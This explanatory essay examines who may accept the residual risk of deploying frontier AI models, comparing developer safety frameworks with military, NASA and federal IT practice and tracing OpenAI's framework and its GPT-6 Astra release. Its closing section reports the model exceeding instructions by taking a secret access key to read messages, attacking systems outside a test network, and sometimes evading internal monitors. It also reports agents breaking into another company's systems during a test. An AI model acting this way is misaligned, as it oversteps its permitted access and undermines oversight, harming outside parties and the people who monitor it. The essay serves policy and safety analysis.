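# Who is authorized to accept the residual risk of deploying a frontier model

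## What it means to accept residual risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. Before a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google deploys one, whether to customers and the public or internally, its staff test the model for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, restrict who has access and guard its files against theft. These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. Someone therefore has to decide whether to deploy the model despite the danger that remains after testing and safeguards.

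Outsiders often cannot tell who accepts the residual risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which are their published policies for assessing severe risks and deciding on deployment. Ten earned at least half marks for describing how they reach a go or no-go decision. Seven earned 10% or less for naming who owns a risk, and the study found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may have clearer rules in private.

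### Assessment, mitigation and acceptance

Risk managers in other industries have a settled vocabulary for this situation. The current version, ISO's *Risk management* (2022), comes from the International Organization for Standardization under the number ISO 31073 and replaced the older ISO Guide 73. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) carries the same text without changes. Four of its terms matter here:

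- Risk assessment is the work of identifying risks, analysing them and comparing the results with criteria for what is acceptable. It answers the question of how large the risk is.
- Risk treatment is any process that modifies a risk. Writers on AI usually call it mitigation when it lowers the risk.
- Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment.
- Risk acceptance is an "informed decision to take a particular risk".

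An engineer who estimates how often attackers will get past a model's refusals is assessing risk, and a colleague who adds a monitoring system that catches half of those attackers is mitigating it, but neither has authorized anything. Comparing a risk with criteria comes closest to a decision, because an analyst may conclude that the risk is "acceptable". Even then, a manager can turn down a risk that meets the criteria, or accept one that doesn't if the company's rules permit it. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27005 (2022) makes a similar distinction, with separate headings for approval by risk owners and for acceptance of the residual risks. ISO defines a risk owner as the person or body with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk.

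According to a note to its definition, residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Whoever approves a release therefore accepts both the dangers in the test report and any that the testers missed. Unidentified risk is a large part of the problem with frontier models. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on their commitments to search for previously unknown kinds of risk, nine scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. Another note provides for monitoring and review of accepted risks, so approval can be revised after release.

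ISO wrote its vocabulary for risks that organizations face, so it fits frontier models awkwardly. Much of the risk from a frontier model falls on people outside the company, who often don't decide whether to accept it.

### Kinds of authority

Several people or bodies may have a say over the same release, and their powers can differ a good deal.

- A recommendation is advice that the decision-maker may reject.
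- A decision is the yes or no itself. The person who holds this authority can accept the residual risk without anyone else's agreement, unless another rule requires it.
- A veto is a right to withhold a consent without which the deployment cannot go ahead.
- A power to reverse is a right to overturn a decision that someone else has made. Unless its holder uses it, the deployment goes ahead.
- External approval is a veto in the hands of someone outside the developer, normally a government body.

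In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and recommend separating advice on risk from decisions about it. They propose a senior executive who is accountable for the risk management process but does not make the risk decisions, because, they argue, managers without independent advisers tend to give way to deadlines and performance targets. The drawback is that a decision-maker can overrule an adviser who is right. The adviser's influence then depends on what the decision-maker must do to reject a recommendation, such as give written reasons or inform the board.

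A veto and a power to reverse can look alike on an organization chart, since a board with either one can stop its chief executive. But if the board does nothing, the release is blocked under a veto and goes ahead under a power to reverse.

This default also determines who has to do the work. An executive who needs the board's consent must call the meeting, supply the evidence and wait. If the board can only reverse a decision, its members must learn of it in time, find the evidence and stop a launch that is already under way, when customers may already be using the product. The case for giving the board only the power to reverse is mostly practical. A company may update its models far more often than its board meets, and requiring consent would delay updates that fix faults as well as dangerous releases. A veto suits rare, serious decisions, provided that someone has defined which decisions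 those are.

### One release under different rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Monday. The safety team advises a one-month delay, and a committee of five has voted 3 to 2 against release. The chief executive wants to release it, and the board has not met. The table shows what happens under seven different rules.

| Rule | Outcome on Monday | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
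| The chief executive decides; the safety team and the committee recommend | Release | The chief executive changes course |
| The committee decides by majority | No release | One member switches sides |
| The chief executive decides, but the safety team has a veto | No release | The safety team consents |
| The chief executive decides, but the committee has a veto and consents by majority | No release | One member switches sides |
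| The chief executive decides, but the board has a veto | No release | The board meets and consents |
| The chief executive decides, and the board has a power to reverse | Release | The board meets and overturns the decision |
| A regulator must approve | No release | The company applies and the regulator agrees |

Each person's opinion and the evidence about the model are the same in every row of the example. The second and fourth rows have the same outcome on Monday, but their outcomes would differ if the committee favoured release and the chief executive opposed it. Only a committee with the power to decide, rather than just a veto, could then release the model over the chief executive's objection.

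Procedural rules can also determine whether a model is released. If the committee needs four votes out of five to block a release, the release goes ahead even if members vote 3 to 2 against it. If the law treated unanswered applications as approved, a regulator would allow a release by not responding.

The row with the power to reverse depends on whether anyone can undo the release, which the rules don't determine. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the board can meet on Wednesday and order it switched off, though this won't undo any harm done in those two days. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, people everywhere may have copies that the board can't recall. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible practices for developers, includes releasing a model in small or reversible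 ways before large or irreversible ones. This would keep the power to reverse useful. The people in the example could also take a middle course, such as a release to a few vetted customers, if someone has the authority to attach conditions to an approval.

### Who writes, interprets and amends the threshold

Developers often try to settle part of the argument before release by agreeing that if a model reaches a certain capability, they will not proceed without a certain safeguard. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must keep its security at a stated level. This is meant to keep the annual risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, development stops until it can.

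Such a rule moves the authority to accept risk to the people who set the rule and the people who apply it. Someone chose the 1%, and so chose how much risk the company will take. Someone else has to judge whether the model has reached 60%. In the invented company, the model might score 57% on a first run and 62% after the testers give it better tools and more attempts. If the safety team decides which score counts, it holds something close to a veto, even though the company's rules describe its role as advisory.

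The right to amend can matter more than both of these. If the chief executive may raise the threshold to 65% on the Friday before the release, then the chief executive decides, because the threshold constrains only an executive who chooses not to change it. If every amendment needs the board's consent, the board can block such a change, although it may have no role in any single release.

The UK government's list includes thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also allows for periodic refinement, because nobody knows what future models will be able to do. For accountability, it suggests that the board might sign off the policy and that named individuals might answer for key decisions. In a company that followed this suggestion, the board would approve the thresholds and named individuals would answer for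 how they are applied.

In practice, developers' safety policies leave plenty of room for interpretation. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve developers at 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and found phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a meaningful increase in what an attacker can do) with no explanation of what counts as meaningful. Developers also amend their policies. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its policy, and published a long explanation of its reasons.

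None of this proves bad faith. According to the study, a revision may reflect something learned, or it may change the public wording but not internal practice. Models also improve so fast that a fixed threshold would soon be wrong. It matters more whether the person who wants the release can make the change alone, and whether the change comes before or after the test results.

### No agreed standard for "acceptable"

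In older industries, the person who accepts a risk often has to keep it within a limit that someone else has set. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples in their survey of unresolved problems in risk management. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration sets this limit, and individual companies have no say in it. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

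Frontier developers have nothing comparable. They mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Capability tests give some idea of what harm is possible, but they don't measure how many people would try to cause it or how well their targets could defend themselves. Some developers won't release a model that crosses a threshold, while others add safeguards and then decide again. Many leave out the safety margin that European guidance calls for to cover testing errors and improvements made after the test. In the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, no developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

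Some developers judge a model's risk by comparison instead of measuring it directly. Under the marginal risk argument, a deployment is acceptable because it adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Ziosi and colleagues found that such comparisons use a variety of baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model, competitors' models and an earlier state of the world. The same model might pass against one baseline and fail against another. If each release adds a little risk to a baseline that includes the last release, the total can grow large without any single decision looking unreasonable. European transport regulators also judge new systems against existing ones, but they apply a stricter principle, that a new system may not add any risk.

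Adding up different risks is harder still. A model may carry a low risk of helping with biological weapons, a moderate risk of helping with cyberattacks and some risk of manipulating its users. The survey found no agreed way to combine these into one judgment, or to decide whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out the model. Some researchers and developers favour safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety cases make the reasoning behind a decision to deploy easier to inspect, but they cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and the survey warns that they may create false confidence.

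Ziosi and colleagues class one of these gaps, the uneven use of acceptance criteria, as a failure of implementation, meaning that the field broadly knows what to do but has not done it. They attribute another, the problem of combining risks, to a poor fit between frontier AI and traditional methods, which suggests that borrowing from aviation will not solve it. For now, the person who accepts the risk of a frontier model usually works inside the organization that chose the standard. That person therefore has wider authority than an aviation manager, who can misjudge whether an aircraft meets the required figure but cannot choose the figure.

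### Deployment inside the company

Developers usually use a new model for their own research and software before they release it to the public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines this practice as use "only within the provider's walls". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. In the invented company, the model may have been writing the company's code for months by the time the committee votes on it.

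There is a case for treating internal use more lightly, because the company controls the environment and the users are its own employees. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, grant that this lets developers accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance. But they also note that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. A fault or misuse can therefore affect the next generation of models, including those later released to the public.

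Internal safeguards also leave residual risk. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Internal use poses a practical difficulty because it has no launch day. Engineers adjust the model, connect it to another system or let it run longer without supervision, and no single step looks like a release that needs someone's signature. As under a power to reverse, the deployment goes ahead unless somebody intervenes. Kwon and Casper add that outsiders are poorly placed to intervene, because internal use produces no customer complaints, press coverage or independent tests. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies may largely lack internal rules for these decisions.

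An authorized decision to accept the risk would need a trigger other than a launch, such as staff first gaining access to a model, or the model receiving permission to change the code that trains its successor. Too many triggers would slow ordinary research, but with too few, the riskiest uses would begin without anyone accepting the risk.

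## Weapons, spaceflight and government computers: acceptance by rank

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is a standard that engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. It requires an authorized official to accept the risk from a weapon system's known hazards before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to them, in a test or in service. NASA and the federal agencies that run government computers have their own rules for the same decision. In each case, the rules identify the official who decides and what that official must sign.

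### Weapons: the size of the risk determines who signs

Engineers working under MIL-STD-882E rate every hazard for severity and probability. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal hazards could make people miss days of work, and negligible ones could cause only lesser injuries or losses.

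The probability levels run from frequent to improbable. An appendix gives example figures in which "remote" means between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "improbable" means less than one in a million. Each program chooses what to count, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item, and must document any numerical definitions it uses. The two ratings together give the risk level.

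| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. Training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard there.

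The risk level then determines who may accept the risk, under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on the engineering of defense systems:

- High: the component acquisition executive, who heads weapons buying for a military service, or the defense acquisition executive, who does so for the whole department.
- Serious: an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs.
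- Medium and low: the program manager, who runs the program and answers for its cost and schedule.

A program manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot accept a risk that might kill someone unless the probability is in the lowest band. But the matrix does not prohibit any risk outright, and the standard has no equivalent of civil aviation's fixed limit on failures. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate official is willing to accept without more mitigation, so a sufficiently senior person may accept even a high risk.

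Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a user representative must also formally concur, which in effect gives the representative a veto. When the system enters service, the representative is a command or agency that speaks for its users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. The representative must hold a rank equivalent to the accepting official's, presumably because a junior officer would find it hard to refuse a senior one. The public has no such representative, although engineers must consider dangers to the public when they identify hazards.

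### A flawed gear in the V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an airplane. Steel impurities called inclusions can cause its transmission gears to crack. One such failure brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people on board. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reviewed the Navy's unpublished December 2024 risk assessment of the problem.

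The severity was rated catastrophic because a gear failure had already destroyed an aircraft. The Navy had records of 20 inclusion failures in about 800,000 flight hours, most of which had not endangered the aircraft. Counting only the crash and two near misses gave a rate of 3.75 per million flight hours, while a calculation based on the amount of steel in the critical gears gave an upper estimate of 7.45 per million. Both rates count as remote. A catastrophic and remote hazard is a serious risk, so the authority to accept it rests at the level of program executive officer, with the users' concurrence.

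To reduce the risk, the Navy restricted aircraft with newer gearboxes, because most of the failures had come early in a gear's life. The program also chose a purer steel that should make inclusion failures 85% less likely. Reducing the upper estimate by that amount leaves about 1.1 catastrophic failures per million hours, just above the one-in-a-million threshold. According to the assessment, the risk would remain serious "for the foreseeable future".

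Applying the same reduction to the observed rate would leave about 0.6 per million. The hazard would then count as improbable and the risk as medium, so the program manager could accept it without the users' formal concurrence. The Navy had good reason to use the more cautious figure, because the observed rate rests on only three events. But whoever chooses between two defensible estimates may also determine who can accept the risk, much like the safety team that decides which test score counts. The matrix is also coarse, because "remote" covers a thousandfold range. A gear that failed 900 times per million hours would have the same rating as this one and need the same official's approval.

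Marine, Air Force and Navy commanders signed acknowledgments of the assessment, and the V-22 returned to service. The upper estimate of the failure rate was roughly 75 times the one-in-ten-million level in the Defense Department's airworthiness handbook. The Navy defended the decision by saying the aircraft is essential to national defense.

### Known risks that stayed unresolved

The Osprey's earlier history shows that rating a risk correctly does not ensure that it is controlled. According to The Air Current, the Navy had known about inclusions for more than a decade before the crash off Japan but had not told the aircraft's operators. Another fault, in which the clutch slips and suddenly re-engages, first appeared in 2010. The program rated its severity as catastrophic and its probability as remote, but had no effective measures against the worst outcome until 2023, a year after a fatal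 crash.

A Navy review in December 2025 listed 12 unresolved Osprey risks with that rating. It found that risks already in the Navy's database, but not dealt with in time, had led to catastrophic outcomes in 5 of the aircraft's 12 worst mishaps over four years (quoted in Defense One, 2025). *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the 28 unresolved risks it examined had a median age of about nine years.

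So the department had a clear rule about who could accept a risk, but was much less clear about who had to reduce it. In *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony to Congress for the audit office, Moldafsky (2026) said that nobody was clearly responsible for periodically reviewing the work on known risks. Officials also blamed shifting funding and difficult engineering. Nineteen of the assessments were still "open", meaning the program had identified a risk but had not yet analysed or mitigated it. While the aircraft keeps flying, leaving an assessment open has much the same practical effect as accepting the risk, even if nobody has signed for it.

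The matrix also rates hazards one at a time. If the ratings are accurate, 12 hazards rated catastrophic and remote would together cause at least 12 catastrophic failures per million flight hours, but no single entry shows that total. The Navy's review found that the command did not regularly re-examine accumulated risk once an aircraft had its certificate. Program executive officers must now review all their programs' risks every year. The department agreed with the recommendations in GAO's report, including one to make someone responsible for resolving known risks, but the recommendations were still open in July 2026.

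### Spaceflight: engineers who can take a dispute upward

Two disasters in which managers went ahead with a risk that engineers had questioned did much to shape NASA's present rules. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and no shuttle had flown with seals colder than 53°F. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation, and a vice president signed the new one. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

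The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials with final authority over the launch had never heard of the engineers' objections. It also found that Marshall's booster manager had waived a formal launch constraint concerning the O-rings for six consecutive flights. The engineers could only advise, and the managers who rejected their advice also controlled whether more senior officials heard it.

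In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue them. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had been put in the position of proving the shuttle unsafe, when the usual requirement is to prove it safe. The board called for an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers from them. The authority would be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

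NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one manager, never a committee, accountable for each decision to accept risk. For a program or project, this is usually its own manager, acting within limits agreed with the next level up. A technical authority, who is a senior specialist in engineering, safety or health, must then agree or disagree that the technical case is sound, that the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and that the risk is acceptable. If the technical authority disagrees, the decision moves up one level of management. Otherwise, the manager must still report the acceptance one level up, so that someone there can track the total risk.

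A higher manager may accept the risk despite the objection, so this is less than a full veto, but the manager who wants to fly cannot settle the dispute alone. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to approve the second shuttle flight after Columbia, because of the remaining danger from foam. The agency's Administrator, Michael Griffin, knew about their objections when he decided to launch, unlike the senior officials in 1986. Neither official appealed, since the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly.

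NASA also treats waiving or relaxing a safety requirement, or cancelling a promised test, as risk acceptance, even when nobody describes it that way. These decisions can increase the risk, so they need the same justification and signatures as any other risk acceptance. An AI developer with this rule could not raise a capability threshold just before a release by editing a policy document unless someone signed for the additional risk.

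The signed record must include the case for accepting the risk, the assumptions behind it, an evaluation of the total risk and the reasons for the decision. The manager must also have found that NASA has done everything practical to remove or reduce the danger. Each unit sets an interval for reviewing the assumptions, so that an acceptance doesn't continue indefinitely after the facts behind it have changed.

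When a decision puts people at risk, the official spokesperson for those people and their chain of supervisors must formally consent on their behalf. The Rogers commission had similarly proposed that the shuttle crew's commander or a representative take part in accepting the vehicle for flight. For risks to the general public, the Administrator consents. The head of the agency that wants to fly therefore also consents for people who live under the flight path, and it is debatable whether that counts as consent in any moral sense.

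### Government computers: permission that can expire

A federal computer system needs an "authorization to operate" before it goes into use. Butler and Douglas, in a guide for software teams, describe this as a senior official's decision to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018).

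The authorizing official makes the decision. First, the system's owner documents its safeguards, an assessor tests them, and the owner lists the remaining weaknesses with a plan for fixing them. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses. Staff may prepare the decision, but the official must make and sign it personally. At NASA, the chief information officer must approve the appointment of every authorizing official, so a project cannot choose a sympathetic one on its own.

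Suppose an agency builds a system to handle benefit claims, and the assessor finds two weaknesses. The authorizing official might approve it for use in one office for one year, provided the owner fixes both weaknesses within 90 days. If the agency later wants to connect the system to another department's records, the original approval doesn't cover the new risk. When the year ends, the approval expires unless the official renews it.

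Agencies can replace the end date with ongoing authorization. *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide by the software company Rise8, describes a signed memorandum that sets how often the official must review the system and decide whether the risk is still acceptable. This suits software that changes every week, and frequent reviews may catch problems that a yearly renewal would miss. But without an end date to stop it, the system can keep running when nobody acts, so this control depends on how well the reviews are done.

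An end date on the risk acceptance would have made a difference to the Osprey. MIL-STD-882E requires a new acceptance when a risk proves higher than officials thought, but not when a known risk goes unaddressed, as happened with the Osprey for nine years.

### Comparing these rules with an AI developer's

Four features of these systems are easy to look for in a developer's published rules, although no system fully has all four.

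| Feature | Weapons | Spaceflight | Government computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk needs a more senior official | Yes, through the matrix | Yes, above limits agreed between levels | A senior official decides for each system |
| Acceptance is in writing and can lapse | Written; new acceptance if the risk changes | Written; periodic review of the assumptions | Written; end date or regular review |
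| Technical dissent has its own route upward | None in the standard's mandatory sections | Yes, one level up at a time | The assessor reports findings to the official |
| Someone speaks for those exposed | Users must concur in serious and high risks | Spokesperson and supervisors consent for the crew; the Administrator for the public | The official accepts the risk on others' behalf |

The comparison is limited because in all three systems a government accepts risk mostly for its own missions. In weapons and spaceflight, the people in most danger are also usually trained members of the organization, with commanders who can speak for them. The company that accepts the risk of a frontier model expects to profit from the release, and the third parties exposed to that risk, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help, have no commander to speak for them.

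Hazards are also easier to measure in the older fields. The Navy could count gear failures over 800,000 flight hours, but a frontier model's risk depends partly on attackers, who adapt to its safeguards. NASA has a similar difficulty with deliberate attacks on its own systems. Its rules recommend estimating how likely an attack is to succeed if someone attempts it, because the chance of an attempt may be impossible to estimate with confidence. Capability tests of frontier models also don't measure how often people will attempt an attack.

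Under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense has engineers assess software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control. They don't rely on probability alone, because past failures are a poor guide to how new software will behave. Software that could cause a death, and that acts without anyone being able to intervene safely, needs the most demanding checks, including analysis of its design and code. If a defense program skips or doesn't finish those checks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager can then pay for the work or prepare the case for a more senior official to accept a high risk. A similar rule for frontier models would send many decisions to the most senior officials, because engineers cannot yet analyse a model's weights as thoroughly as ordinary code.

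The severity scale would need changing too. Its top category starts at one death or a $10 million loss, so a model that might help someone kill thousands would get the same severity rating as a faulty gear that could kill one person. The department lets programs adapt the categories with formal approval, and an AI developer could add higher ones. But each higher category would need a more senior person to accept the risk, and nobody in a company ranks above the board.

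## OpenAI: the chief executive decides

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sends every severe risk to the same person, whereas the US military sends more serious risks to more senior officials. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive makes the final decision on each deployment it covers, or designates someone else to make it. An appendix to version 2, dated 15 April 2025, specifies that this includes "accepting any residual risks". The appendix sets no minimum rank for the designee.

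### The Safety Advisory Group recommends

The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

Before a deployment, staff run automated tests for these capabilities and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. The group weighs the scores along with how reliable the tests were, and it can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts.

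For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm in the planned deployment, how well the safeguards work against each route to harm, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

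Every recommendation goes to the chief executive, who can reject it. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms and may want to be reappointed. If the members disagree, the chair decides for the group. Leadership can also act without the group's advice, so members cannot delay a release by withholding it. A decision to deploy takes effect unless the board reverses it. Under these rules, the invented company whose committee voted 3 to 2 against release would still put the model on sale on Monday.

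The group still has some influence. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and decides whether unclear cases fall under the framework. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so a chief executive who overruled the group might have to explain the decision to staff.

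### High and Critical capability

The framework has two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while one with Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

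- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The threshold a model reaches affects when someone has to decide. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and OpenAI must protect the model's files from theft during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework says OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls needed to meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified them, and the framework gave examples only for High. Someone would therefore have to write the standard for the first Critical model as well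 as apply it.

At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The newsletter ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the phrase sets no real standard, because sufficiently minimizing a risk would be enough at any level of capability. The framework lists ways to test each safeguard, such as paying outsiders to attack it, but doesn't specify the results a safeguard must achieve. Once the chief executive agrees that the safeguards are sufficient, the remaining risk is acceptable by definition, and nobody has to state how large it is.

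### What changed after 2023

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), already made the chief executive the default decision-maker and let leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group. It had no wording about accepting residual risk, but it allowed OpenAI to deploy only models whose remaining risk was rated medium or below. Staff were to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards in place and rate that risk as low, medium, high or critical.

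| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or designee | The same, expressly including acceptance of residual risk |
| Condition for deployment | Risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is high or lower | For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards; a halt until OpenAI specifies the standard |
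| Who appoints the advisory group | Chief executive, after consulting the board | Chief executive |
| What the board receives | Documents on each case, without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and any reports it requires |
| Outside checks on tests | Independent audits | Third-party tests when OpenAI considers them warranted and they are available |

OpenAI had a technical reason for dropping the ceiling. It called repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model flawed, and preferred to examine each safeguard separately. A model that refuses the test questions can score low even though a determined attacker could still extract the answers. The old rule still gave people something definite to check, since a rating of "high" after safeguards would have ruled out release, and the new rule has no equivalent rating.

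The revision loosened some requirements but made the definition of Critical cyber capability stricter. In 2023, the first condition required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. The 2025 version requires a model to do this only in many well-protected critical systems, so a model reaches the top category sooner. GPT-6 Astra became the first to reach it in 2026.

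### From warning to release in four weeks

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The pause included some of the training for Astra, which was still in development, although Astra had played no part in the incident.

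OpenAI warned about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice dated 7 August. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

By 18 August many of those projects were still waiting. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff were expected to pause the monitored activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false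 alarm. A release, by contrast, goes ahead unless the chief executive or the board stops it.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a widely used browser without expert guidance. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it adapted the attack to the official release. It also gained control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

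Other evidence was less alarming. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although the model solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have used the lack of a successful attack to argue for a High rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

The biological assessment shows how much such ratings depend on thresholds that the company sets. Astra was rated High and scored below the Critical threshold on all four current tests. On one, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI described as preliminary. For the other three, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and acknowledged that setting a threshold was difficult.

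In the 1 September announcement, OpenAI also gave the finding that mattered for release: it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after it had first been unable to rule out the Critical rating.

The standard version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks, including building a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working attack demonstrations under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model the public uses therefore still has the dangerous ability, and the safeguards have to keep people from using it.

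### Risks that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published a good deal about what its safeguards might not catch, both in the system card and in a shorter summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The main risks were these:

- **Misuse.** Attackers may get past the safeguards. Without its other protections, Astra resisted 91.5% of a set of manipulative requests for help with hacking. Four outside companies found no serious way around the full set of safeguards, but OpenAI considers it likely that some broadly reusable methods exist for any model of this kind.
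- **Unauthorized actions.** Astra sometimes goes beyond its instructions. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, monitors flagged 34 serious cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but took a secret access key and used it to read messages.
- **Attacks on outsiders.** The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tests in a simulated network. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out such access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.
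- **Weaker monitoring.** Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misconduct than its predecessor's did. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitors for customers may also miss harmful actions or react too late.
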